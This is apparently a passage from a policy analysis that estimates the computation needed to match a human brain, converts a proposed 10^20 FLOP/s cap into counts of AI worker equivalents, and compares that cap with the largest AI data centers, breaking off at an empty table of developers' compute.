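A human brain can do every kind of mental work that people do, so an estimate of its computing power doesn't depend on choosing whose tasks to time. The usual figure is 10^15 FLOP/s, which Epoch AI used to check its count of digital workers. Its best-known source is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, though the methods he reviews give estimates from 10^12 to nearly 10^22 FLOP/s.

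### What the 10^15 figure means

Carlsmith asks how many operations per second a computer would need to perform any task a brain can, given the right software. He doesn't assume that the brain does anything like floating-point arithmetic, so he doesn't ask what speed it runs at. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the builder knows of only one other bridge. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, though a better design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is steel, it has no clear equivalent in bricks, but an engineer can still work out how many bricks would do the same job.

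The figure is therefore probably enough computing power to run the finished system, and the minimum could be much lower. It doesn't include training, which could take far more computation, and there may be nobody who knows how to write the software.

The budget also assumes that memory and the links between chips are fast enough to keep every arithmetic unit busy. It therefore counts achieved operations and not peak capacity. At a utilization of 10% to 30%, a cluster would need a peak of 3 × 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to do 10^15 useful operations per second. (Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for the signals between brain cells. This would roughly halve the requirement under a law that counts 16-bit operations, but a factor of two hardly matters here.)

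### From brain cells to operations

Carlsmith gives the most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to imitate the brain's parts. The brain has about 100 billion neurons. Each sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons across junctions called synapses. A neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them.

The number of spikes that reach a synapse each second is the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate:

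(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spike per second) = 10^13 to 10^15 per second

Different assumptions about the firing rate are one of the main reasons published estimates differ. Many earlier authors assumed around 100 spikes per second, which would raise the result at least a hundredfold. Neurons can fire that fast, but they can't sustain that rate. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of just 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings may also exaggerate the average, because researchers tend to record the most active cells.

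When a spike arrives, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can imitate this with one addition per spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's high estimate allows 100 FLOP per spike. That covers another researcher's figure of 40 FLOP for how the effect rises and fades over time, and leaves some room for anything else the simple model misses.

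A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires. The simplest model he considers needs about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane, needs about a million. For learning, he again allows up to 100 FLOP per spike. This seems generous if the brain learns at all like a neural network, since the standard training method takes only two or three times as much arithmetic as running the network.

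| What the computer imitates | Low estimate (FLOP/s) | High estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes arriving at synapses | 10^13 (1 FLOP each) | 10^17 (100 FLOP each) |
| Neurons firing | 10^13 (100 FLOP/s per neuron) | 10^17 (1 million FLOP/s per neuron) |
| Learning | under 10^13 | 10^17 (100 FLOP per spike) |
| Other signals, such as hormones and non-neuronal cells | little | little |

The rows agree so well partly because Carlsmith didn't estimate them independently. He started from one FLOP per spike, added a margin of 10 to 100, and checked whether it would cover the other processes. He left out the other signals because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes, and because the experts he consulted didn't treat them as central.

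He finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. His median of about 10^15 FLOP/s is for software that works somewhat like a brain, and other software might need less.

Counting parts can greatly overstate how much computation a machine does. Carlsmith illustrates this with Nvidia's V100 chip, which has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Assuming one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual 10^14 FLOP/s. Counting the brain's parts may similarly overstate the computing power needed to match it, because a computer doesn't need as many copies of the same information. Markus Meister, whose estimate of 10 bits per second for human thought came up earlier, told Carlsmith that the brain uses huge numbers of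 neurons to represent the same variable, probably because single neurons are unreliable.

### Checks by other methods

Another approach, the functional method, starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, which processes images before they leave the eye. He assumed that each of its million output fibers carries the results of ten edge or motion detections per second. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations, so the retina would need 10^9 calculations per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, so he estimated roughly 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

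The retina does more than Moravec counted, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual spikes need far more arithmetic. Scaling their computation up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. But these networks may be much larger than necessary. One of them would use about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict how 2,500 cells respond to a small black-and-white image. An efficient image classifier can identify the objects in ten larger color images per second with half as many FLOP/s.

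Carlsmith also scales up from that classifier. He supposes that recognizing images as well as people do would take 100 times as much computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that this task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity. The visual cortex contains between 1% and 10% of the brain's neurons, so matching the whole brain would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He admits that he made up some of these inputs. The result is weak evidence that his main range isn't far too low.

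What he calls the limit method uses physics to set a rough upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each useful step erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can stand in for each step, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match it. Neither assumption is a law of nature. A computer can in principle calculate without erasing anything, but such computers are extremely hard to build, and the brain is warm, noisy and wasteful by their standards.

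The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. On one rough estimate, a V100 moves data faster than the brain does, which suggests that its 10^14 FLOP/s might also be enough to match the brain. The research project AI Impacts used the ratio of communication to arithmetic in supercomputers and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Comparing memory also suggests a figure above 10^14 FLOP/s, because storing the strengths of all the brain's synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Carlsmith gives little weight to any of these estimates.

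Some much larger estimates are for a different task, emulating a brain, which means copying its inner workings in software. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation this would take in 2008.

| Level of detail in the copy | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10^18 |
| The cells' chemistry (metabolome) | 10^25 |
| Random behavior of single molecules | 10^43 |

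The consensus in an informal poll at a brain emulation workshop was that copying a brain would require a level of detail between the second and third rows. An AI that drafts contracts doesn't need to copy anyone's brain, so the lower rows matter little for counting workers. The second row is also doubtful, since Carlsmith notes that it doesn't seem to fit the method used for the rest of the chart, whose inputs would give 10^19 for that row.

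### Forecasts that use higher figures

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. They use this estimate to judge whether AI could do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They treat the estimate as very uncertain. They give an 80% chance that the AI would need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and 10,000 times as much, or 10^16 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The AI might need less than the brain because engineers face fewer constraints than evolution did, or more because early versions of a technology are usually crude.

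For such figures to be right, each spike arriving at a synapse would have to account for at least 100,000 FLOP, and possibly 100 million, given the 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second in Carlsmith's review.

One way to estimate the brain's computing power is to assume that every synapse is recalculated at short, regular intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. At 1,000 updates per second, this takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s if each update uses one FLOP, and 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s if each uses 1,000. Some brain simulations work this way. But if a synapse doesn't change between spikes, the updates between them are unnecessary. Frequent updates would matter more if the chemistry of learning keeps changing the synapse between spikes.

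Single neurons may also be more complicated than the simple models assume. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, which comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The complexity came from one type of receptor on the neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive most of its input. When that receptor was removed from the simulation, a much smaller network was enough.

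Carlsmith finds this suggestive but gives it little weight. The researchers thought a smaller network could probably make the same predictions, and they were trying to predict every spike to the millisecond, which may not matter for thinking. Also, a system can be hard to predict without being able to do useful computation, as with a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast.

The branching shape of dendrites may also limit how much computation they add. Suppose a neuron receives 1,000 inputs. Adding them up and doing one further 10-FLOP calculation takes 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each process 100 inputs in this way before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. Even with one branch per input, the total would rise by a factor of about 11. This argument is weaker if the branches need updating every millisecond, because the computer would have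 to do their calculations even when few spikes arrive.

The brain's energy supply is a stronger reason to doubt 10^21. Cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, and the brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second. To perform 10^21 FLOP/s, it would have to get five useful operations out of each molecule. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules for anything as useful as one FLOP. On that assumption, 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s is more than enough to match the brain.

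The cost of current AI is also evidence against the high figures, at least for the work it can already do. Supplying 10^20 FLOP/s would take 100,000 H100s at their theoretical peak. At the Amazon rental price Milkweed used, about $12 an hour per GPU, one worker would cost over $1 million an hour. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a programmer's work for $1 to $10. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a much higher bar than programming, so this doesn't refute their forecast, but it makes 10^20 a poor conversion rate for the tasks AI does today.

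*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the brain's computation is a good upper bound on what an AI would need to think as well and as fast as a person, and adjusts Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate modestly downward. It also mentions the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that such an AI would need very little computation, and a forecast on the site Metaculus that it would need orders of magnitude more.

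A single figure may not suit all kinds of work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, links the computation available for training and running AI to both the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for them. If the hardest tasks took 10 or 100 times as much computation as average ones, a given cluster could supply only a tenth or a hundredth as many workers for them, but the number available for easy tasks would stay the same. The model also measures computation in "effective" FLOP, which adjust for improvements in algorithms, whereas a legal cap counts physical operations.

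### Why the brain and token estimates disagree

A language model can write at the pace of human thought with far less than 10^15 FLOP/s. A model with 125 billion active parameters needs 250 billion FLOP per token. At Epoch AI's rate of 8.4 tokens per second, it performs about 2 × 10^12 useful FLOP/s, roughly 1/500 of Carlsmith's figure.

Most of this gap disappears when the comparison is based on finished work. Applying the middle token multiplier of about 7 narrows the gap to a factor of about 70. Also counting the prompts the model reads raises utilization from about 5% to 30%, which multiplies the model's operations by about six and leaves a gap of roughly 12.

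| Computation for one person's worth of work | Peak FLOP/s, middle | Peak FLOP/s, range |
|---|---|---|
| From tokens | 3 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^12 to 8 × 10^15 |
| From the brain, at 10% to 30% utilization | 3 × 10^15 to 10^16 | 3 × 10^13 to 10^18 |

The ranges overlap by more than two orders of magnitude, so the remaining difference could easily come from error in either estimate. It could also be real, because the brain's computing power supports abilities that language models lack. People learn on the job and remember what they learned, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. People also see, move and plan over months.

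Leaving out the parts of the brain that an office worker doesn't need would probably not lower the estimate of computing power much. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people live without one, some with only mild effects on intelligence. But it accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass and less than a tenth of its energy use. Carlsmith doubts that such omissions would change the estimate by even a factor of ten.

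The brain may also store more than an AI model does. It has 36 to 360 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has parameters. If the missing abilities depend on how much a system stores, developers could build larger mixture-of-experts models with little extra arithmetic per token, and an inference rate cap would not prevent this.

### Which estimate to trust for future systems

For current AI systems, the token estimate is the better guide. It uses measurements of the machines that a cap would restrict, and it accounts for idle chips, long prompts and failed attempts. The brain estimate depends on guesses about which biological details matter, and Carlsmith's main range alone spans a factor of 10,000.

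The token estimate is much less useful for work that models can't yet do. A developer might make that work possible with a larger model or much longer reasoning, and either would raise the computation per worker. The brain is the only available example of a machine that can do all of this work. Christiano also expects that, for some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, no software could do every human task with far less computation than the brain's methods require.

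The brain's computing power may be a poor guide to how much the first AI that can do everything people do will need. Engineers can use more energy and more reliable parts than evolution could, but their first designs may be wasteful.

Researchers could test the two estimates by measuring how many operations AI uses on work it has only recently learned to do. At 10^15 FLOP/s, an hour of human work takes 3.6 × 10^18 useful operations, while the middle token estimate is about 3 × 10^17. If AI learns to run a months-long research project and still needs 10^18 or more operations per hour of human work after developers have had a year or two to make it efficient, the brain estimate will look about right. If the number soon falls to 10^17 or less, 10^15 FLOP/s was far more than enough. Measurements taken right after a breakthrough would be weak evidence, because new abilities tend to need more computing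 power at first.

The two estimates already show signs of converging on hard tasks. At the top of the token range, the same model would write 1 million tokens for each hour of human work and perform about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, including its reading. That is nearly half of Carlsmith's figure, but much of the computation goes into false starts that a better model might avoid.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a neuroscience experiment that could also settle part of the question. They would try to teach a single living cortical neuron a task that their seven-layer network can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Christiano is very skeptical that a neuron could learn this. Success would be strong evidence that the simple models miss most of what neurons can do, and that 10^15 FLOP/s is too low for a computer that works the way a brain does.

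## How many workers 10^20 FLOP/s supports

With current models, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on peak capacity would allow about 360,000 people's worth of work at any moment, or 1.1 million workers on eight-hour days. This assumes that each written token per second takes 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s of capacity and that an hour of human work takes 200,000 written tokens:

10^20 / (5 × 10^12) = 20 million tokens per second

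20 million × 3,600 / 200,000 = 360,000 people's worth of work

Both inputs are middle values, and using the ends of their ranges gives anywhere from 12,000 to 12 million workers. These headcounts are new calculations from published inputs, and the people who published those inputs might not accept the results.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's 85,000 employees each use about 1 million written tokens a day, assuming that the models read 25 tokens for every one they write. At that rate, a system that writes 20 million tokens per second could supply 1.7 million people, or 20 times Meta's workforce.

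### Results from each method

The table divides 10^20 FLOP/s by several estimates of the computation needed to match one person's thinking or work. The third column assumes that the cap counts achieved operations and that all of them go into the output. The last column assumes that the cap counts peak capacity and that utilization is 10%. All the results are numbers of people working at any given moment, so the equivalent number of eight-hour workers is three times as high.

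| Method | FLOP/s per person | Cap on achieved operations | Cap on peak capacity | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, as published | 10^15 to 10^16 | 10,000–100,000 | 1,000–10,000 | thinkers |
| Aguirre, with the prefix corrected | 4 × 10^12 | 25 million | 2.5 million | thinkers |
| Model with 100 billion active parameters, 8.4 tokens per second | 1.7 × 10^12 | 60 million | 6 million | thinkers |
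| Same model, 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour | 6 × 10^12 to 6 × 10^13 | 2–18 million | 200,000–1.8 million | finished work |
| Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, rescaled | 5 × 10^13 | 2 million | 200,000 | finished work |
| Carlsmith's range for the brain | 10^13 to 10^17 | 1,000–10 million | 100–1 million | brains |
| Aguirre's estimate for o3 on puzzles | 10^20 | 1 | none | puzzle solvers |
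| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' range for the brain | 10^20 to 10^21 | 1 or none | none | brains |

A utilization of 10% is realistic for written tokens. Todd's *How much AI inference can we do* derives this figure for GPT-4 from SemiAnalysis' estimate that 128 A100 chips could write a million tokens for $4.90. If each chip costs $1 an hour, the cluster must write 26 million tokens an hour, or about 57 per chip per second. That is about 10% of the 560 a chip could write if arithmetic were the only limit, though a chip that had to read all the active weights from memory for each token could write only four. A commenter on the post got 3,200 written tokens per second from eight H100s, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with long prompts and ordinary software, which is a utilization of about 6%.

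The results for achieved operations are too high for the 100-billion-parameter model because it also has to process prompts. If it processes eight prompt tokens for every token it writes, only a ninth of its operations are used for writing, and the 60 million thinkers become fewer than 7 million. The last column is less affected because its 10% utilization for written tokens already allows for prompt processing.

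"None" in the table means the system would run slower than a person. An AI that needed 10^21 FLOP/s to match human speed could still run under a cap of 10^20 achieved operations per second, but it would take ten days to do a person's day of work, a delay that matters mainly for urgent tasks.

The o3 estimate is the only one of these very high figures that describes a real AI system. Aguirre thinks OpenAI's model probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI. Competent people solve one in 10 to 100 seconds, so matching their speed would take around 10^20 FLOP/s, the entire cap. But at GPT-4's corrected figure of 560 billion FLOP per token, o3 would have produced 2 to 18 billion tokens per puzzle, which is hard to believe. The thousandfold error in Aguirre's GPT-4 figure may have carried over to his o3 estimate. Without that error, o3 would need about 10^17 FLOP/s,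 and the cap would allow 1,000 puzzle solvers.

### OpenAI's computing in autumn 2025

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's inference chips could perform about 10^25 useful operations a day in autumn 2025, or 1.16 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A cap of 10^20 achieved FLOP/s would therefore allow one system to use 86% of the computation that OpenAI had for serving all its users. The right-hand column multiplies the other figures by 0.86.

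| | OpenAI, autumn 2025 | At the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Useful operations per second | 1.16 × 10^20 | 10^20 |
| Tokens per day | 19 trillion | 16 trillion |
| Worker equivalents, at the pace of human thought | 80 million | 68 million |
| Worker equivalents, from METR's tasks | 2.4–24 million | 2–21 million |
| Combined median | 7 million | 6 million |
| 90% confidence interval | 400,000–300 million | 350,000–260 million |

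These workers have eight-hour days, so the 6 million in the right-hand column do as much as the 2 million in the first table, who work around the clock.

A cap on peak capacity would allow far fewer worker equivalents. OpenAI's 480,000 H100 equivalents had a combined 16-bit peak of 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s, nearly five times the cap. Under the cap, an operator could use only 100,000 of them, enough for about 1.5 million worker equivalents. If the law used the chips' 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, the number would fall to about 730,000. At the round 10% utilization used in the first table, the number would be 600,000.

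The choice of precision also affects a cap on achieved operations, but in the opposite direction. Aguirre says regulators should establish factors for converting other precisions to 16-bit operations. If they counted each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, an operator could perform twice as many operations at 8-bit as at 16-bit, and the cap would allow 12 million worker equivalents.

Epoch AI's numbers may also understate how many tokens the chips could produce. Dividing 10^25 operations by 19 trillion tokens gives about 530 billion operations per token, near the top of Epoch's range for GPT-5. Generating a token may take fewer operations than that, with much of the computation going into processing prompts. The token estimate also relies partly on how much people used ChatGPT, so it may leave out idle capacity. If the chips could have produced 100 trillion tokens a day, the upper end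 of the hardware-based estimate, the cap would allow about five times as many workers.

A newer estimate for AI research is higher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the same method but round OpenAI's output to 10^13 tokens a day. They divide this by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models wrote in each RE-Bench run and get 20 million researchers, give or take about a factor of ten. If those tokens also take 10^25 operations a day, the cap on achieved operations would allow about 17 million researchers, with a range of 1.7 to 170 million.

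Chan and colleagues' estimate is higher than Epoch AI's because it assumes fewer tokens per day of work. Epoch AI's median implies 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, more than five times as many. Chan and colleagues also describe a future workforce, since they assume AI that matches expert researchers and costs about as much to run as today's models.

### Which inputs matter most

Logarithms make the inputs easy to compare. The formula multiplies and divides the inputs, so the logarithms of their ranges add up. In base 10, a range spanning a factor of 10 counts as 1, and one spanning a factor of 100 counts as 2.

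| Input or choice | Range | Largest effect on the result | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-compute estimate, if it replaces the token estimate | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 10,000× | 4.0 |
| Written tokens per hour of human work | 30,000 to 1 million | 33× | 1.5 |
| Cap on achieved operations or peak capacity | 10% to 24% utilization | 4× to 10× | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Active parameters | 50 to 300 billion | 6× | 0.8 |
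| Utilization, counting only written tokens | 2% to 10% | 5× | 0.7 |
| People at any moment or forty-hour employees | 1 to 4.2 | 4.2× | 0.6 |
| Precision at which the law counts peak capacity | 16 bits or 4 bits | 4× | 0.6 |
| Pace of human thought, if one counts thinkers | 7 to 13 tokens per second | 1.9× | 0.3 |

Lawmakers can settle some of these uncertainties by drafting the cap clearly, and anyone who quotes a headcount can say which unit it uses. For a cap on 16-bit peak capacity, that leaves three uncertain inputs in the token estimate: tokens per hour of work, active parameters and utilization. Their ranges multiply to a factor of 1,000 (3.0 in base-10 logarithms), which accounts for the full range from 12,000 to 12 million workers.

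The true number is unlikely to be at either end of the range, because all three inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is to square the logarithms, add them and take the square root. This gives 1.85, or a factor of about 70 between the low and high ends. Centered on 360,000, the range becomes roughly 40,000 to 3 million people's worth of work at any moment.

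The errors may not be independent. Hard tasks tend to need both more tokens and longer contexts, which lower utilization, so the range could be wider. But a larger model might finish a task in fewer tokens, which would partly offset the extra FLOP it uses per token.

Tokens per hour of work account for about two thirds of the sum of squares. If companies disclosed exactly how many active parameters their models use, the overall range would narrow from a factor of 70 to about 47. Better measurements of token use that halved the logarithm of its range would narrow the overall range to about 20. A regulator who wants to know how many workers a cap allows would therefore learn more by measuring AI agents' token use on real jobs than by asking for parameter counts.

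If output per peak FLOP/s kept growing about 1.8-fold a year, as in Li's index, the number of workers that a fixed cap on peak FLOP/s could support would double every 14 to 15 months, even if operators kept using the same model.

### Smaller models, larger models and longer reasoning

An operator can choose which model to run under the cap and how long it reasons. The table varies one or two inputs at a time from the middle estimate for a cap on peak capacity, with utilization fixed at 5%.

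| System | Active parameters | Tokens per hour of human work | People's worth at any moment | Eight-hour workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | 125 billion | 200,000 | 360,000 | 1.1 million |
| Small model | 32 billion | 200,000 | 1.4 million | 4.2 million |
| Very large model | 2 trillion | 200,000 | 22,000 | 68,000 |
| Agent that reasons 100 times longer | 125 billion | 20 million | 3,600 | 11,000 |
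| Very large model that reasons 100 times longer | 2 trillion | 20 million | 225 | 680 |

The small model has as many active parameters as Kimi K2.6, which scored about as well on Epoch AI's index of capabilities as GPT-5 did in August 2025, and eight points below GPT-5.5. Under the cap, an operator could run several times as many workers by giving up less than a year of progress. The gain would be smaller if the weaker model needed more tokens or more attempts.

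Long contexts could erase the gain. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks imply that Kimi K2.6 could do the work of 4.5 million people with 8,000-token prompts and 1.3 million with 25,000-token prompts. With 128,000-token prompts and no cache, the number falls to about 100,000.

A cap might allow far fewer of the most capable agents than the middle estimate suggests, because the best closed models may need considerably more compute than it assumes. Li and Bye estimate that top-tier agents running nonstop on the hardware producible from 2025 through 2027 would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. DeepSeek V4 Pro agents on the same hardware would work as many hours as 8 billion employees, or 11 to 57 times as many. DeepSeek V4 Pro probably has 50 to 90 billion active parameters. If model size explained the whole gap, a top-tier model would have at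 least 550 billion active parameters, well above the range in the sensitivity table. Longer contexts or less efficient serving could explain some of the gap.

An agent that needs 20 million tokens for an hour of human work would be too expensive for most jobs. At GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million written tokens, it would cost $600 an hour, compared with $50 to $100 for a programmer. A company might still pay that for a hard research problem, and a cap would limit the company to a few thousand people's worth of such work. The operator could also split the capacity evenly between the small model and the very large one, which would provide 700,000 people's worth of routine work and 11,000 people's worth of work that needs the larger model.

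The range from 40,000 to 3 million workers is the best of these estimates for current AI systems doing tasks they can already do, if the cap applies to peak capacity. If the cap applied to achieved operations instead, the range would be 4 to 10 times higher. The estimate of 60 million thinkers also describes a current kind of model, but it measures how much text the model could write, which is much easier to produce than finished work.

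The lower results are mostly for hypothetical systems. No company is known to run a model with 2 trillion active parameters. Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s would allow 100,000 workers under a cap on achieved operations, but it assumes software that could do everything a brain can, which nobody has written. The limit would be one worker or none only if the AI needed at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate.

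Aguirre argues that people don't need "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses" to make good use of AI. On the middle estimate, his cap would allow about a million digital workers even if it counted peak capacity. Whether they could be geniuses depends on the model. The cap restricts the model only indirectly, because larger models and longer reasoning use more of the allowed FLOP/s.

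## How 10^20 FLOP/s compares with real data centers

At 16-bit precision, 100,000 H100s have a peak of about 10^20 FLOP/s. The largest AI data center reached that capacity in September 2024. By late November 2026, the largest had almost 15 times that capacity, and about 30 sites had more than the proposed cap would allow one system to use.

### The cap in chips, megawatts and dollars

The number of chips the cap allows depends on precision, because a chip does more operations per second on shorter numbers. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with 100 B200s, so a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow 10,000 of them, which would cost about $500 million at his price of $50,000 each. That count is right for 4-bit numbers, on which a B200 does about 10^16 FLOP/s. At the 16-bit precision he recommends, a B200 does only about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 2.5 times as many as an H100, so the cap would allow 40,000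 B200s, which would cost $2 billion.

An H100 draws 700 watts and costs about $25,000, according to Epoch AI's data on chip sales. 100,000 chips would draw 70 megawatts (MW) and cost $2.5 billion, but a working cluster also needs servers, networks and buildings. A worked example in Epoch AI's documentation uses 1,500 watts of IT power (electrical capacity for computing hardware alone) per installed H100, or 150 MW for the whole cap. Cooling and other overhead add another 20% to 50%.

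A real building gives nearly the same result. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 12,963 H100s, 19 MW and a cost of $720 million for the first building at Microsoft's SAT14 site in San Antonio. Reaching the cap would take almost eight such buildings.

The table scales this building and four other sites to 10^20 FLOP/s. The figures for the other sites come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *AI data centers updates*.

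| Site | Main chips | Chips needed for the cap | IT power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | Google TPU v7 | 43,000 | 72 MW | $2.7 billion |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 40,000 | 85 MW | $3.2 billion |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 150,000–170,000 | 127 MW | $4.8 billion |
| SAT14, first building | Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 147 MW | $5.6 billion |
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 140,000 | 210 MW | $7.9 billion |

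Every site's cost comes to about $38 million per megawatt, whatever its chips, so Epoch AI seems to calculate cost from power at a single rate. That would ignore large differences in chip prices. A Trainium2 costs $4,000 according to Epoch AI's sales data, so 150,000 would cost $600 million, compared with $2.5 billion for the equivalent H100s. A 10^20 FLOP/s cluster at New Carlisle could therefore cost well under $4.8 billion.

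### The largest sites

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings, usually within 10 kilometers of each other, that run AI hardware and share an owner or operator. The buildings don't have to be networked together. The table shows Epoch AI's latest estimates for the five sites with the most computing capacity, along with each estimate as a multiple of 100,000 H100 equivalents.

| Site | Users | H100 equivalents | Multiple of the cap | IT power |
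|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 14.8 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 10.2 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 818,000 | 8.2 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 7.7 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 7.7 | 636 MW |

Epoch AI calculates H100 equivalents from 8-bit speeds, while Aguirre counts 16-bit operations. The multiples are still correct for any chip that, like the H100, is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. This holds for Nvidia's GB200, which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at both precisions. If a future chip gained more from 8-bit numbers, its H100 equivalents would overstate its 16-bit capacity.

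These estimates change quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, the same as in August, when the site had 1,112,000 H100 equivalents. Since then, the site has added 3.6 times the cap in computing capacity. New Carlisle had 686,000 H100 equivalents until October 19, when Epoch AI began to count two more buildings as operational. It chose that date using the rule of thumb that a building opens about five months after its roof is complete, with four months added for unfinished cooling equipment.

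Epoch AI infers a site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, or from the number and type of chips if it knows them. About 80% of the time, its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The five largest sites would all exceed the cap even if their estimates were seven times too high.

### When sites passed the cap, and how many have

In August 2024, the largest site was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100 equivalents. Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns, reached 100,000 on September 2, 2024, according to Epoch AI, and was the first site in its data to reach 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Exactly 100,000 H100s would have a peak 1% below the cap. Colossus 1 had doubled in capacity by February 2025, so the cap was half the capacity of the largest site when Aguirre proposed it in March 2025.

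If the law counted 8-bit operations, Papillion would already have been over the limit in August 2024. Another site may have passed it earlier, because Epoch AI mostly tracks data centers that opened in 2024 or later.

In June 2026, about 25 sites in Epoch AI's data had at least 100,000 H100 equivalents. Meta has since expanded two newly tracked sites past that threshold, Aiken with 147,000 and Los Lunas with 134,000. Epoch AI expected four more sites to pass it by the end of August, which would bring the total to about 30. Sites near the threshold could fall on either side of it. For example, Los Lunas would be below it if the estimate were 1.4 times too high. At 8-bit precision, the threshold would be 50,000 H100 equivalents, and at least ten more sites would exceed it.

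Data centers can open later than projected. In the June data, a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was projected to reach 990,000 H100 equivalents in mid-November. That would make it the third largest in the world, but it isn't among the current top five, and the count of 30 excludes it.

The true number is probably higher. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the sites it tracked in September held only about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Much of the rest may be in smaller sites, which are harder to find.

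Most of the sites over the cap are in the United States, which has received 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, compared with about 10% for China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Huawei's sites at Horinger and Wuhu have about 81,000 and 53,000 H100 equivalents, both below the cap at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI expects each to reach at least 140,000. For now, an international agreement to cap each site at 10^20 FLOP/s would mainly restrict American operators, which might make it easier for China to accept and harder for the United States.

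Alibaba's site at Zhangbei shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether a site is over the limit. In June, Epoch AI estimated that it had 130,000 H100 equivalents. By September, Epoch had lowered its estimate to 32,000, based on 213,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips, a slower model made for the Chinese market. The site has 169 MW of IT power, enough for twice the limit if it used the same chips as Colossus 2, so an inspector who knew only its power supply could overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of six.

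### Developers and the world total

Developers often use several data centers, and most large data centers belong to someone else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity that each of five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Multiple of the cap |
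|---|---|---|---|
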